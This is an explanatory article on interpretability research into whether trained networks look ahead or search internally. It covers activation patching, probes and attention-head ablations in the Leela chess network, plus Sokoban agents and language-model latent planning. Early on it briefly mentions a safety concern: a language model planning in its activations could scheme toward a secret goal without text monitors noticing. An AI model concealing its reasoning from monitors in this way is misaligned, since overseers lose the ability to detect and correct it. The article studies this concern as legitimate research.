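# Evidence of internal look-ahead and search in trained neural networks

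## What counts as planning inside a neural network, and how is it looked for?

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers a little at a time until the outputs match a set of examples or earn more reward, so nobody writes down the procedure the trained network follows. When a network plays good chess or completes a rhyme, its procedure may include a kind of thinking ahead, in which possible later moves or words help determine the next one. It may instead consist only of a very large number of rules of thumb about the present situation. Programmers give ordinary chess engines a routine for looking ahead. Several research groups have asked whether training alone can produce something similar, and how anyone could tell.

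Researchers have looked inside networks that play chess, agents that play Sokoban (a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around walls onto targets), small networks trained to find paths, and language models, which write text one word or word fragment at a time. Their interest is partly scientific and partly about safety. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a language model that plans without writing its plan down could scheme, meaning work towards a secret goal, without anyone who monitors its text noticing.

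The methods come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, require such work to engage with the network's internals and to support its causal claims by intervening on those internals. Much of the disagreement about planning concerns the second requirement.

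### What happens inside a network

A network processes its input in layers, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. They change with every input while the weights stay the same, so any trace of planning for a particular move or sentence must be in the activations.

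Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer divides its input into positions. In a language model each position holds a token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined, each of the 64 squares of the board is a position. At every position the transformer keeps a running vector (an ordered list of numbers), and each layer adds its result to that vector instead of overwriting it. The running vector is the residual stream. A textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, gives the rule as

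$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is whatever that layer computes. After the last layer, the vector is the original encoding of the input plus the sum of everything the layers have added. Information from an early layer can therefore survive to a late one. It also means that an experimenter can interfere in a fairly clean way, by adding a vector of their own or by swapping one vector for another.

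Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward block, also called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads copy information between positions. For each pair of positions, a head computes a weight that sets how much one receives from the other, which makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head in the Leela network. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. At the end, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible output and rescales the logits into probabilities.

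The Leela network has a fixed depth of 15 layers, so any look-ahead it does for a move has to fit within them. A language model has more room because it runs one forward pass per token and takes its own output back in as input, so it can work through a problem in writing. Hanna and Ameisen use the term "latent planning" for planning that stays in the activations and never reaches the text. Some game-playing agents get extra steps through recurrence. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban-playing DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) agent, a recurrent network that carries an internal state from one move to the next and runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before each action.

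### Why strong play leaves the question open

Grandmaster-level chess play is at best weak evidence that a network calculates variations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) built a system that demonstrates this in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

Researchers trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to imitate the judgements of Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that searches through possible continuations. Stockfish estimated the winning chances of every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games, which produced 15.3 billion training examples. The trained network receives a position and one candidate move and predicts the win percentage. To play, the program computes this prediction for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value. The program never sets up the board that would result from a move or considers the opponent's replies.

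This system reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, with a puzzle counted as solved only if every move in the sequence was right. DeepMind's AlphaZero solved 95.6% with an explicit search of 400 simulations, and 56.1% when its policy network (the part that ranks moves) played alone. Memorisation can't explain the system's puzzle score, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appear in its training data.

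At least two explanations remain. The network may have learned an enormous collection of heuristics, rules that pick an action from features of the current position without working out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues give the example of the knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from their geometry alone. They also point to earlier evidence that networks with residual streams tend to add up the results of many shallow computations, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the network may have learned to do a compressed search of its own within its 16 layers. Ruoss and colleagues also mention this possibility, since search is an iterative computation and a transformer might learn to unroll the iterations across layers.

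One experiment compared smaller networks with equal numbers of parameters but different depths. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32, so it generally improved with depth, but not steadily. Depth would help a network run an unrolled search, but it would also help one build complicated heuristics out of simple ones. I can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

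Weak play is just as hard to interpret. In one game against a human, a smaller version of the network had a forced checkmate in three moves but played a move that led to mate in five. This does not show that the network had no plan. Its training data assign a win percentage of 100% to every forced mate, however long, and it has no record of its own previous moves, so even a network that searched perfectly inside its layers could have chosen the slower win.

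Two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations, as Barez and colleagues write in their survey. For years, this made it unclear whether agents trained on Sokoban were planning. DRC agents solve more puzzles when they get extra time before moving, as one would expect of a planner, but complex learned heuristics might produce the same pattern. Bush and colleagues therefore treated the result as a reason to examine the network's internals rather than as proof of planning.

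### Heuristic, look-ahead, search and planning in one maze

People use these four words loosely, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another. A small maze helps show how they differ.

An agent stands at a junction, and the exit is five squares to the east, behind a wall. The east corridor stops at the wall. The west corridor bends north and leads round to the exit in twelve steps, so the right move is to step west.

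An agent might use the heuristic "take the corridor that points towards the exit", which fails in this maze. The heuristic "if a wall separates you from the exit, take the corridor that leads away from the exit" works in this maze and perhaps in many others, but an agent that follows it has still computed nothing about any step after the first.

Look-ahead also requires the agent to represent some future step, such as the turn north at the bend, and that representation has to help determine the present step west. The agent needs to represent only one route, which it may simply have recalled as a familiar one, and it doesn't need to consider the eastern corridor.

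An agent that searches generates several sequences of moves and compares where they lead. For example, if it finds that going east ends at a wall and going west ends at the exit, it steps west because that sequence has the better outcome.

Planning means forming a sequence of future actions, evaluating its consequences and letting it guide the present action. Search is the usual way to do this, but planning can involve very little search. For example, an agent could form one route, find that a step runs into a wall, repair that step and set off, without ever considering two complete routes at once. An agent that recalls a route without checking where it leads looks ahead but doesn't plan in this sense.

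In the maze, all these kinds of agent take the same step west. A different maze might distinguish some of them, but for every such test there is a more elaborate heuristic that would pass it. In a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, it's hard to put a limit on how elaborate the heuristics could be.

### Two working definitions

Researchers have needed definitions that they can check against activations, and two of them recur in this literature.

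Bush and colleagues define planning for agents that act in an environment. A plan is a sequence of potential future actions, and an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They compared this definition with those from other fields and found it close to most of them. Classical AI treats planning as a search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In neuroscience, Mattar and Lengyel describe it as choosing actions by the desirability of their outcomes. The main difference is with reinforcement learning (training by reward), where planning normally involves an explicit world model, a separate component that predicts what the environment will do. Bush and colleagues require only that the agent predict consequences in some way. Their agent has no explicit world model, so the usual definition would have ruled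 it out as a planner regardless of what it computed internally.

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for planning in language models. Both concern the model's internal representation of a word *t* that it has not yet written. In forward planning, this representation causes the model to write *t* at some point after the next token. In backward planning, it also causes the model to write a context in which *t* fits. For example, both conditions hold if a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has a representation of *accountant* that leads it to write *an* instead of *a*, and then *accountant*.

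In an example from Hanna and Ameisen, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent *Austin* before it writes *is*, and deleting that representation may prevent *Austin* from appearing afterwards. This is forward planning, but they count it as falling short of planning because the model would have written *is* for any state and capital, so the intermediate text doesn't depend on how the sentence will end.

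Evaluation is central to the definition for agents but absent from the one for language models, so a language model could meet both conditions after considering only one word. Preparing a context for a later word has no precise equivalent in Sokoban. The findings that "language models plan" and that "Sokoban agents plan" can therefore both be correct while describing different abilities, and neither necessarily implies search.

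### Reading activations with a probe

The easiest way to look for a plan is to train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input and predicts some piece of information, such as which way an agent will turn at a bend. The network's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a vector $w_k$ of the same length as the activation vector $g$ and computes a logit

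$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

which is the sum of the products of their entries. The answer with the highest logit wins. To turn logits into probabilities, one takes the exponential of each and divides by the total.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Let the activation be $g = (2, -1)$, with $w_{\text{north}} = (1, 0)$ and $w_{\text{south}} = (0, 1)$. The logits are 2 and −1, and the probability of north is $e^2/(e^2 + e^{-1})$, or about 95%. The same result looks simpler in log odds, a scale that many of these experiments use:

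$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With two possible answers, the log odds of north are the difference between the logits, here 3. A probability of 50% corresponds to log odds of 0. Real probes are often not much bigger than the one in this example. Bush and colleagues' simplest probes have 160 parameters (32 activations times five possible answers).

The probe should be small. The layout of the maze determines the correct route, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could work out the route from an activation that stores only the layout, making it look as if the network had found it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, quotes an earlier warning that a complex probe may infer features "that are not actually used by the network". One safeguard is to compare the probe with a baseline. Bush and colleagues trained identical probes on the raw picture of the board, and only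 the margin by which the probes on activations did better is evidence that the network computed the route.

Even a simple probe with a good baseline can detect a different property from the one it was meant to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a probe that reads grammatical category from a language model with high accuracy, though the model may represent only the word's identity, from which the category follows. The paper also notes that a high score shows that information is available but gives little indication of how much it shapes the representation. A low score doesn't rule out a plan, because the network might store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Van Duijn and colleagues call the main weakness of probing its "causal gap", meaning that a network can contain information without using it.

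### Changing activations

Researchers change a network's activations and observe the effect on its output. The standard method is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists several other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts the technique for non-experts, gives a simple example with three forward passes. In the first, a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in" and continues with "Paris", and the experimenter stores its activations. In the second, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" and continues with "Rome". In the third, it reads the Colosseum sentence again, but the experimenter replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one stored from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference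 between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information was somewhere else. A full experiment repeats the replacement at many layers and positions.

Van Duijn and colleagues express the size of the shift as a fraction:

$$\text{Effect} = \frac{P(\text{patched}) - P(\text{corrupted})}{P(\text{clean}) - P(\text{corrupted})}$$

Each $P$ is the probability of the target answer, here "Paris". Suppose it is 90% in the clean run (Eiffel Tower), 5% in the corrupted run (Colosseum) and 73% after the patch. Then the effect is 0.68/0.85 = 0.8, so patching this single activation restores four fifths of the difference.

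Patching also works in the opposite direction. Jenner and colleagues run the network on a chess position that it solves and insert activations from a slightly altered board. If the network then gives the correct move a much lower probability, the replaced activations held information it was using to choose that move. In one experiment, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A drop of that size lowers a move's probability from 50% to 13%, but from 99% to only about 94%, so a large drop in log odds can be a small change in percentage.

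The choice of second input affects what a patch can reveal. If the two boards have little in common, almost every activation differs and swapping them shows nothing specific. For look-ahead, the ideal pair differs only in a small detail that looks unimportant but ruins the winning line several moves later. In the maze, one could block the western corridor just before the exit and leave everything near the junction unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and the way the input is corrupted can also change the conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states it would not normally enter.

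Ablation is a cruder method, in which the experimenter sets a component's contribution to zero and measures how much worse the network does. A component can be a whole attention head or one attention weight between two squares. Variants replace the contribution with its average, with random values or with its value on another input, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats all of these as forms of patching. A large drop in performance means that the output depends on the component, but it does not show what the component contributes. Play would also get much worse without a part that only keeps track of whose turn it is, for instance. A small drop is weak evidence that the component is irrelevant, because other parts of the network can make up for the missing one. Barez and colleagues mention this "hydra effect" and stress that a causal pathway found by ablation may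 be only one of several.

With steering, the experimenter tries to produce a specific behaviour. A common recipe reuses the vectors of a linear probe. To push the network towards answer $k$, one adds $w_k$ to the activation:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

This raises the probe's own logit for $k$ by $w_k^\top w_k$, which is always positive, so the test is whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. If adding the vector for "the agent never enters this square" to a square on the short route makes the agent walk the long way round, then the direction that the probe found has the meaning in the network that the experimenter assigned to it. Random vectors of similar length serve as a control, because a large enough change in any direction may disturb behaviour. Steering has a different limitation from probing, in that a network can respond to an added vector without relying on that representation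 in normal operation. Success in one setting also may not carry over to another task or model, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Transcoder features

All of this requires the experimenter to know what to look for and where. In Sokoban, one can guess that a plan concerns squares and directions, but a language model's plan could be about any word. The model's individual neurons (single entries of an activation vector) also tend to be hard to interpret, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

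Hanna and Ameisen therefore work with transcoders. A transcoder is a separate model trained to imitate one MLP block, taking the same input $h$ and predicting the same output, by way of a much longer vector $z$ in which almost every entry is zero:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a simple function such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, $\tilde{h}'$ is the predicted output, and training determines the matrices $W$ and the vectors $b$. The entries of $z$ are the features. Each transcoder for the Qwen-3 language models in the study has 163,840 features. Because so few are active at a time, a feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept. To label a feature, people look at the texts that activate it most strongly and the words it makes more likely. An "accountant" feature would respond to passages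 about accounting.

Experimenters can also manipulate features easily. They set a feature to zero or multiply it by five, which gives a new vector $z'$, then add the difference $W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$ to the output of the real MLP. The rest of the network runs as usual. They can also compute how strongly each feature feeds into later ones and draw the result as a graph, called a feature circuit.

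A transcoder only approximates the network's computation, and the circuit method accounts for the remainder with an error term that has no interpretation. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses any influence a feature has on where the attention heads attend. A feature may also be missing because the transcoder failed to capture it. Hanna and Ameisen found features for small numbers more often than for large ones and couldn't tell whether the difference came from the model or the transcoder. Interventions therefore matter here as well, because the label "accountant" on a feature is a hypothesis until someone shows that removing the feature changes the model's output from *an* to *a*.

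### A sequence that needs no plan

A successful probe does not by itself show that a model plans. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, even though the task involves no planning.

Suppose a model counting by twos has just written 6. To continue, it needs some representation of the 6 and a rule that adds two. A probe trained to predict the number three steps ahead only has to learn that the activation for 6 goes with 12, the activation for 8 with 14, and so on. It will be perfectly accurate, as would a probe for ten or a hundred steps ahead. But the model has not computed 12. The probe learned to link 6 with 12 from its own training data. A model that always writes the same word is an even simpler case.

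A careless intervention would also make this model appear to plan. Replacing the activation for 6 with the one for 20 makes the model write 22, read it back in, and go on to 24 and 26. The output three steps ahead changes from 12 to 26, as though the model had been holding a target. But if the intermediate outputs are kept at 8 and 10 despite the patch, the third output is 12 again, because the model only ever adds two to the latest number it has written. The patched activation affected later outputs only through the next one, and no later number influenced an earlier one. Hanna and Ameisen's backward condition is designed to rule out this sort of case.

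Something similar happens in real models. Hanna and Ameisen asked several language models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and for some of them a probe could predict the animal fairly well before the sentence began. When they replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal in fewer than 10% of cases. They swapped only the last position, so information elsewhere in the prompt may have preserved the original animal, but the last position was where the probe had found it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes "planning-compatible representations", which a probe can detect, from "causally active planning sites", where patching changes the output. It concludes that strong planning-compatible representations are not generally accompanied by causally active planning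 sites.

Information that a probe can decode from a network is weaker evidence of planning than information that the network demonstrably uses. But even demonstrated use is not conclusive, because the agent in the maze could pass the same patching test whether it recalled a whole route or chose that route after comparing it with three others. To distinguish these cases, experiments must look for the routes it rejected.

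## Does a chess network represent the moves it will play later?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess engines in the world. It normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. In this form, Leela takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move in a single forward pass.

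The Leela network plays well even without search. A Lichess bot that uses a slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has reached blitz and rapid ratings above 2600, below the best human players but far above most amateurs. On tactics puzzles, the version in the study is about as good as the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

Jenner and colleagues use one puzzle as an example throughout their paper. White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, which opens the file in front of the black king. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate. The paper uses "move" for one side's turn (chess players call this a ply or half-move), so the knight sacrifice is the first move, the pawn capture the second and the rook move the third. When the network chooses the knight move, the rook is still on d4 and the file is still closed. The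 question is whether the network already represents the rook on h4, and whether that representation helps it choose the knight move.

### How the network stores a move

Leela has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of the language model GPT-2. Each of the 64 squares is a position in the transformer, with its own residual stream vector of 768 numbers. At the start, this vector encodes which piece stands on the square and which other squares some type of piece could reach from there in one move. The network therefore doesn't have to learn the geometry of single moves, but the input contains nothing about sequences of moves. Leela has 24 attention heads per layer, 360 in total, and unusually small MLPs, so much of its computation consists of copying information between squares.

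This version of Leela learned to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier Leela network. Training therefore pushed its outputs towards those of a search, but did not specify how a single forward pass should produce them.

The original network also takes earlier positions from the game as input. Activation patching would therefore have required a plausible invented history for every altered board. The team trained the network a little further so that it no longer needed the history, and it played as well as before.

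At the end of the forward pass, Leela computes one logit for every pair of squares, representing a move from the source square to the target square. Each logit depends only on the final vectors at those two squares, so what the network has computed about the knight move must end up on the knight's starting square or on g6. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network similarly stores information about future moves, with the rook move represented on d4 or h4, which gave them specific squares to examine. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, later traced a newer Leela network feature by feature and found that the information behind a move gradually converges on its source and target squares.

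### A weaker network chooses the puzzles

Even people don't calculate in every position, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. They wanted positions in which rules of thumb were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move and a principal variation (the best line for both sides) at least three moves long. Then they brought in a second, much weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the main one. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

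- The weak network gives at most 10% probability to each move that the player has to find.
- Leela gives each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gives the opponent's reply at least 50%.

The last condition ensures there is a definite third move to look for. If Black had two good answers to the knight sacrifice, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose, and no probe could predict it reliably. The second condition has a similar purpose. The experimenters know which line Leela might be representing when it solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it could be following any of many wrong lines.

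About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, met the criteria. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek later applied the same criteria to the same network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) and obtained 23,601.

Jenner's post about the project explains that studying a network on such a set amounts to studying how it outperforms the weaker one. Anything both networks can do drops out. According to the post, early results on ordinary tactics puzzles were noisy and often small, and became cleaner once the team discarded puzzles the weak network could solve. The paper states that the team set the numerical thresholds by looking at puzzles and didn't tune them on interpretability results. Still, the paper's averages describe a favourable sample. The filter also removes only heuristics simple enough for a network with 390,000 parameters, so a more elaborate one that needs millions would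 pass.

### The weaker network also chooses the altered boards

Activation patching requires a second board for each puzzle that differs from the first only in a detail that is easy to miss but decisive. The team first made such changes by hand, then used the weak network to find them automatically.

For each puzzle, a program generates a few hundred candidate boards, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving a piece other than a pawn to an empty square. It keeps a candidate only if Leela's probability for the original best move falls below 10% and the weak network's log odds for that move fall by at most 0.2. The second condition removes crude changes, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the square the piece is moving to. The program also discards boards that Leela evaluates as clearly better for the player than the original, since the original move's probability may have fallen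 only because the player can now capture a queen. From the remaining boards, it picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities the least.

In the example, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check. A shallow heuristic would rate the knight move as highly as before, but the line no longer ends in mate.

### Replacing the contents of one square

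The team patched the vector of one square in one layer at a time, covering every square and layer, and measured how much each patch reduced the log odds of the correct move.

In the early layers, h6 inevitably mattered most, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, g6 mattered most, which is unsurprising because the network computes the knight move's logit partly from g6. In the middle layers, however, the most important square was h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The network's architecture doesn't require this. The two boards have the same input at h4, so by the middle layers attention must have brought information about the change on h6 to h4, and the network must be using it there to evaluate the knight move.

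The averages over the whole dataset show the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. Among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. This comparison is demanding because it sets a square chosen in advance against whichever of the 61 others had the largest effect.

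To see what a drop of 1.88 means, suppose that Leela gives the knight move a probability of 50%. Its log odds are then $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and after the patch they are −1.88. Converting back gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.88}} = \frac{1}{1 + 6.55} \approx 0.13$$

so the probability falls from 50% to 13%. A drop of 0.55 from the same starting point would leave it at 37%. But 50% is the lowest starting point that the selection of puzzles allows. If Leela gives the right move 90%, its log odds are 2.20. They fall to 0.32, which is a probability of 58%, and the move is still Leela's first choice.

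The effects also vary a lot around the average. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan, Jenner described them as large where they occur, often lowering a move's probability from 50% or 60% to about 10%, but not very consistent. Some puzzles showed basically no effect even after the filtering. The team looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

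The opponent's reply doesn't seem to have a comparable effect. In the example it lands on g6, the same square as the knight, but even in puzzles where the two squares differ, the reply's target square has no special importance. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best answer doesn't make the first move any worse. They also don't know why the network seems to keep the important information on target squares such as h4 instead of source squares such as d4.

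The overall pattern was similar when the team repeated the experiments using the log odds of winning instead of move probabilities. These odds come from Leela's value head, a small final component that estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss from the same 15 layers.

### One attention weight between two squares

If h4 holds information about the rook move in layer 10 and the network reads the knight move from g6 at the end, some component must carry that information from h4 to g6. The team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, stood out clearly.

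L12H12 has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of sending and receiving squares. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest weight was the one from the third move's target square to the first move's target square (from h4 to g6 in the example). If the largest weight fell on a random pair, this would happen in about one in 4,000 puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

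A large attention weight doesn't prove that the network relies on the information it carries, so the experiment set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, which would take a move from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. It is striking that a single weight can matter this much, since the whole network has about 1.5 million attention weights.

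The order of the layers is also consistent with this. The third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters more after layer 12, which contains the attention head L12H12.

However, the effect stays below 1.5 in most puzzles. The network may have other ways to move the information from h4 to g6 in those positions, or it may not need the information. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also move information backwards, and present L12H12 as one mechanism among several.

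### Following the consequences of the rook move

Giving up a knight to get a rook to h4 makes sense only because of what the rook does there, so a network that looks ahead should work out the consequences of the third move as well as the move itself.

Many of Leela's attention heads follow the movement of a particular piece. In a "rook head", for instance, each square attends mostly to the squares a rook could reach from it. The researchers inspected attention patterns in random positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, spread fairly evenly over the layers. They left out kings and pawns because these were harder to study, and they suspect the network handles queens mainly by combining rook and bishop heads.

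They then tested whether the network uses these heads to analyze a piece on the square where it will stand later. In the example, the test would remove everything that flows out of h4 through the rook heads, except to d4. The network could then still consider the rook's move from d4 to h4, but it should no longer be able to detect that a rook on h4 would attack the king.

The example shows how the ablation works, but it wasn't part of this experiment. The experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the third move, to leave consequences to analyse. The ablation lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Two controls, ablating the heads for other types of piece and ablating the flow out of a random square, had little effect.

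This 60% isn't directly comparable with the 10% for L12H12, because the ablation for a rook move zeroes 63 weights in each of 29 rook heads, about 1,800 in total, while the L12H12 ablation zeroes only one. The heads also do simpler things, such as tracking which pieces attack each other now. But the controls show that both the square and the type of piece matter. In the example there is no rook on h4 yet, so a network that analyzed only the present position would have little use for information about what a rook attacks from there.

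### A probe for the third move

Patching and ablation show that the third move's square is important, but not that it encodes the third move. To test whether it does, the team trained a probe modelled on the attention head L12H12. Like an attention head, the probe scores a pair of squares by multiplying their two vectors together through learned matrices. It is called bilinear because its score is linear in each vector.

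Let $t_1$ be the target square of the first move, which one can read from Leela's output, and $t_3$ that of the third. Let $h_y^L$ be the residual stream vector at square $y$ after layer $L$. The probe's prediction, as Jenner and colleagues write it, is

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U^\top V\, h_{t_1}^L + c\right)$$

Training determines the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$. Each matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 32. The probe scores each square by taking the dot product of the two shorter vectors, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the example, the probe combines the vector at g6 with the vector at each square in turn, and it is right if h4 gets the highest score.

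A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, finds the square that the piece comes from:

$$\Pr(s_3 = y \mid t_3) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left((h_y^L)^\top U'^\top V'\, h_{t_3}^L + c'\right)$$

Here $s_3$ is the source square of the third move, d4 in the example. The researchers trained this second probe with the true $t_3$ but tested it with the square that the first probe predicted.

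They trained separate probes for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the other 30%. Accuracy for the target square mostly rose through the network and peaked at 92% after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Guessing among 64 squares would give less than 2%, so even a random network's activations contain some information about the third move, presumably because they still reflect the layout of the board. Most of the 92% must come from what Leela learned in training. Sandmann and colleagues trained the same type of probe on their slightly larger set of puzzles and reached 90%.

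The 92% figure comes from puzzles selected because Leela solves them and the reply is nearly forced. Without that selection, no probe could have come close to it. A random network is also a fairly weak baseline. Comparing against one shows that the probe doesn't just compute the third move from a scrambled encoding of the board, but a trained network contains many useful facts about a position, and a probe might work out the move from those.

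Jenner told Filan that the probing result alone would have been very suggestive but hard to interpret. The interventions show that the network uses something, but one has to argue that this something is a future move. The two kinds of evidence point to the same squares and roughly the same layers. When the team subtracted the direction that the probe had found, this often spoiled Leela's play, but so did other changes of similar size. They also couldn't make Leela play a different move of their choosing by adding a vector from the probe. There is therefore good evidence that the network uses information stored at h4 and that its activations encode the rook move, but it is less certain that the network uses exactly the encoding that the probe reads.

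### Sacrifices account for much of the evidence

In the example, the knight and the pawn that captures it land on the same square. The first two moves share a target square like this in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering. Sacrifices often follow this pattern, and the weak network is probably bad at finding them, so the filter kept a disproportionate number of them.

Jenner and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments separately for puzzles where the two squares are the same and puzzles where they differ. All the effects were generally much weaker when the squares differed, but the results for residual stream patching, the piece-movement heads and the probe showed the same pattern as before.

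L12H12 was the exception. When the first two moves go to different squares, ablating the weight from the third move's square to the first's has less effect than ablating the other 4,095 weights together, the reverse of the main result. The head also matters much less overall in these positions. The researchers tested whether it sends its information to the second move's square instead and found an even smaller effect. They conclude that the head may have a different function here.

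Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted the same puzzles into finer groups and reached a similar conclusion. L12H12 was the most important head when the first two moves went to the same square and the third went to a different one, and it mattered less in the other groups. When all three moves went to different squares, no single head stood out. L12H12 also had a larger effect in positions that lead to checkmate. The knight sacrifice on g6 has both properties, so it is a nearly ideal position for showing L12H12's effect. Cruz also found other heads that carry information from later moves back to the first, above all L12H17. That head has a larger effect in positions without a checkmate but matters little in lines of only three moves.

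### Ordinary positions and the missing algorithm

The results cover a small and unusual part of chess. According to Jenner's post, the mechanisms seem to be much less common in random positions, though this is an informal observation. The post adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which add up over a game. Filan asked Jenner whether Leela stops looking ahead when the methods detect nothing. Jenner guessed that it always looks ahead to some extent, but that heuristics often settle the move anyway. In that case an ablation would change nothing, because Leela would still find the right move. No experiment in the paper tests this guess.

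The paper also doesn't identify which algorithm the network uses. Leela might start from a promising later move, such as mate on h4, and search for a move that prepares it. Or it might start from candidate moves, such as the knight sacrifice, and evaluate each by its best follow-up. Either method would store information about the rook move at the h4 square and transfer it to g6. Some readers of the post doubted that Leela needs either method, and suspected that it has learned to recognise the whole combination as a pattern.

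Finally, the main experiments all follow a single line of play, the one that wins. Leela could evaluate the knight sacrifice, detect that a piece on h6 spoils it, and default to a safe move without following a second line. Jenner and colleagues therefore use the term "look-ahead" and avoid "search", and later work studied longer lines and positions with two good moves.

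## Does the chess network compare lines of play or recognise long patterns?

Leela uses information stored at h4 when it chooses the knight sacrifice on g6, but the experiments don't show how the network arrives at that information. In the comments on the post by Jenner and colleagues, the LessWrong author p.b. argued that a network could produce all of their results without stepping through any future positions.

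### The knight sacrifice as a learned pattern

On this account, the network first learns a crude association. A knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white queen or bishop controls g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. The network sometimes plays the move when it doesn't work, and it learns exceptions from those failures. For example, Black may have a bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a knight on g2 that guards h4. Eventually the network has a long list of conditions for this motif, several of which concern squares that pieces will occupy only later. This is what p.b. calls multi-move pattern recognition.

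A network that recognises long patterns has to track whether the rook can use h4, so overwriting the activations at h4 would make the sacrifice less likely. A probe could also predict the third move, because that move goes to h4 wherever this pattern applies. If so, patching and probing can't separate the two explanations even in principle, because both require the same information and differ only in how the network obtains it.

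p.b. uses "look-ahead" to mean a general procedure that predicts a move, works out the resulting position and assesses it. Jenner and colleagues use the term more loosely and don't require such a procedure. A sufficiently detailed pattern could meet their definition, so the dispute is partly about how to define the term.

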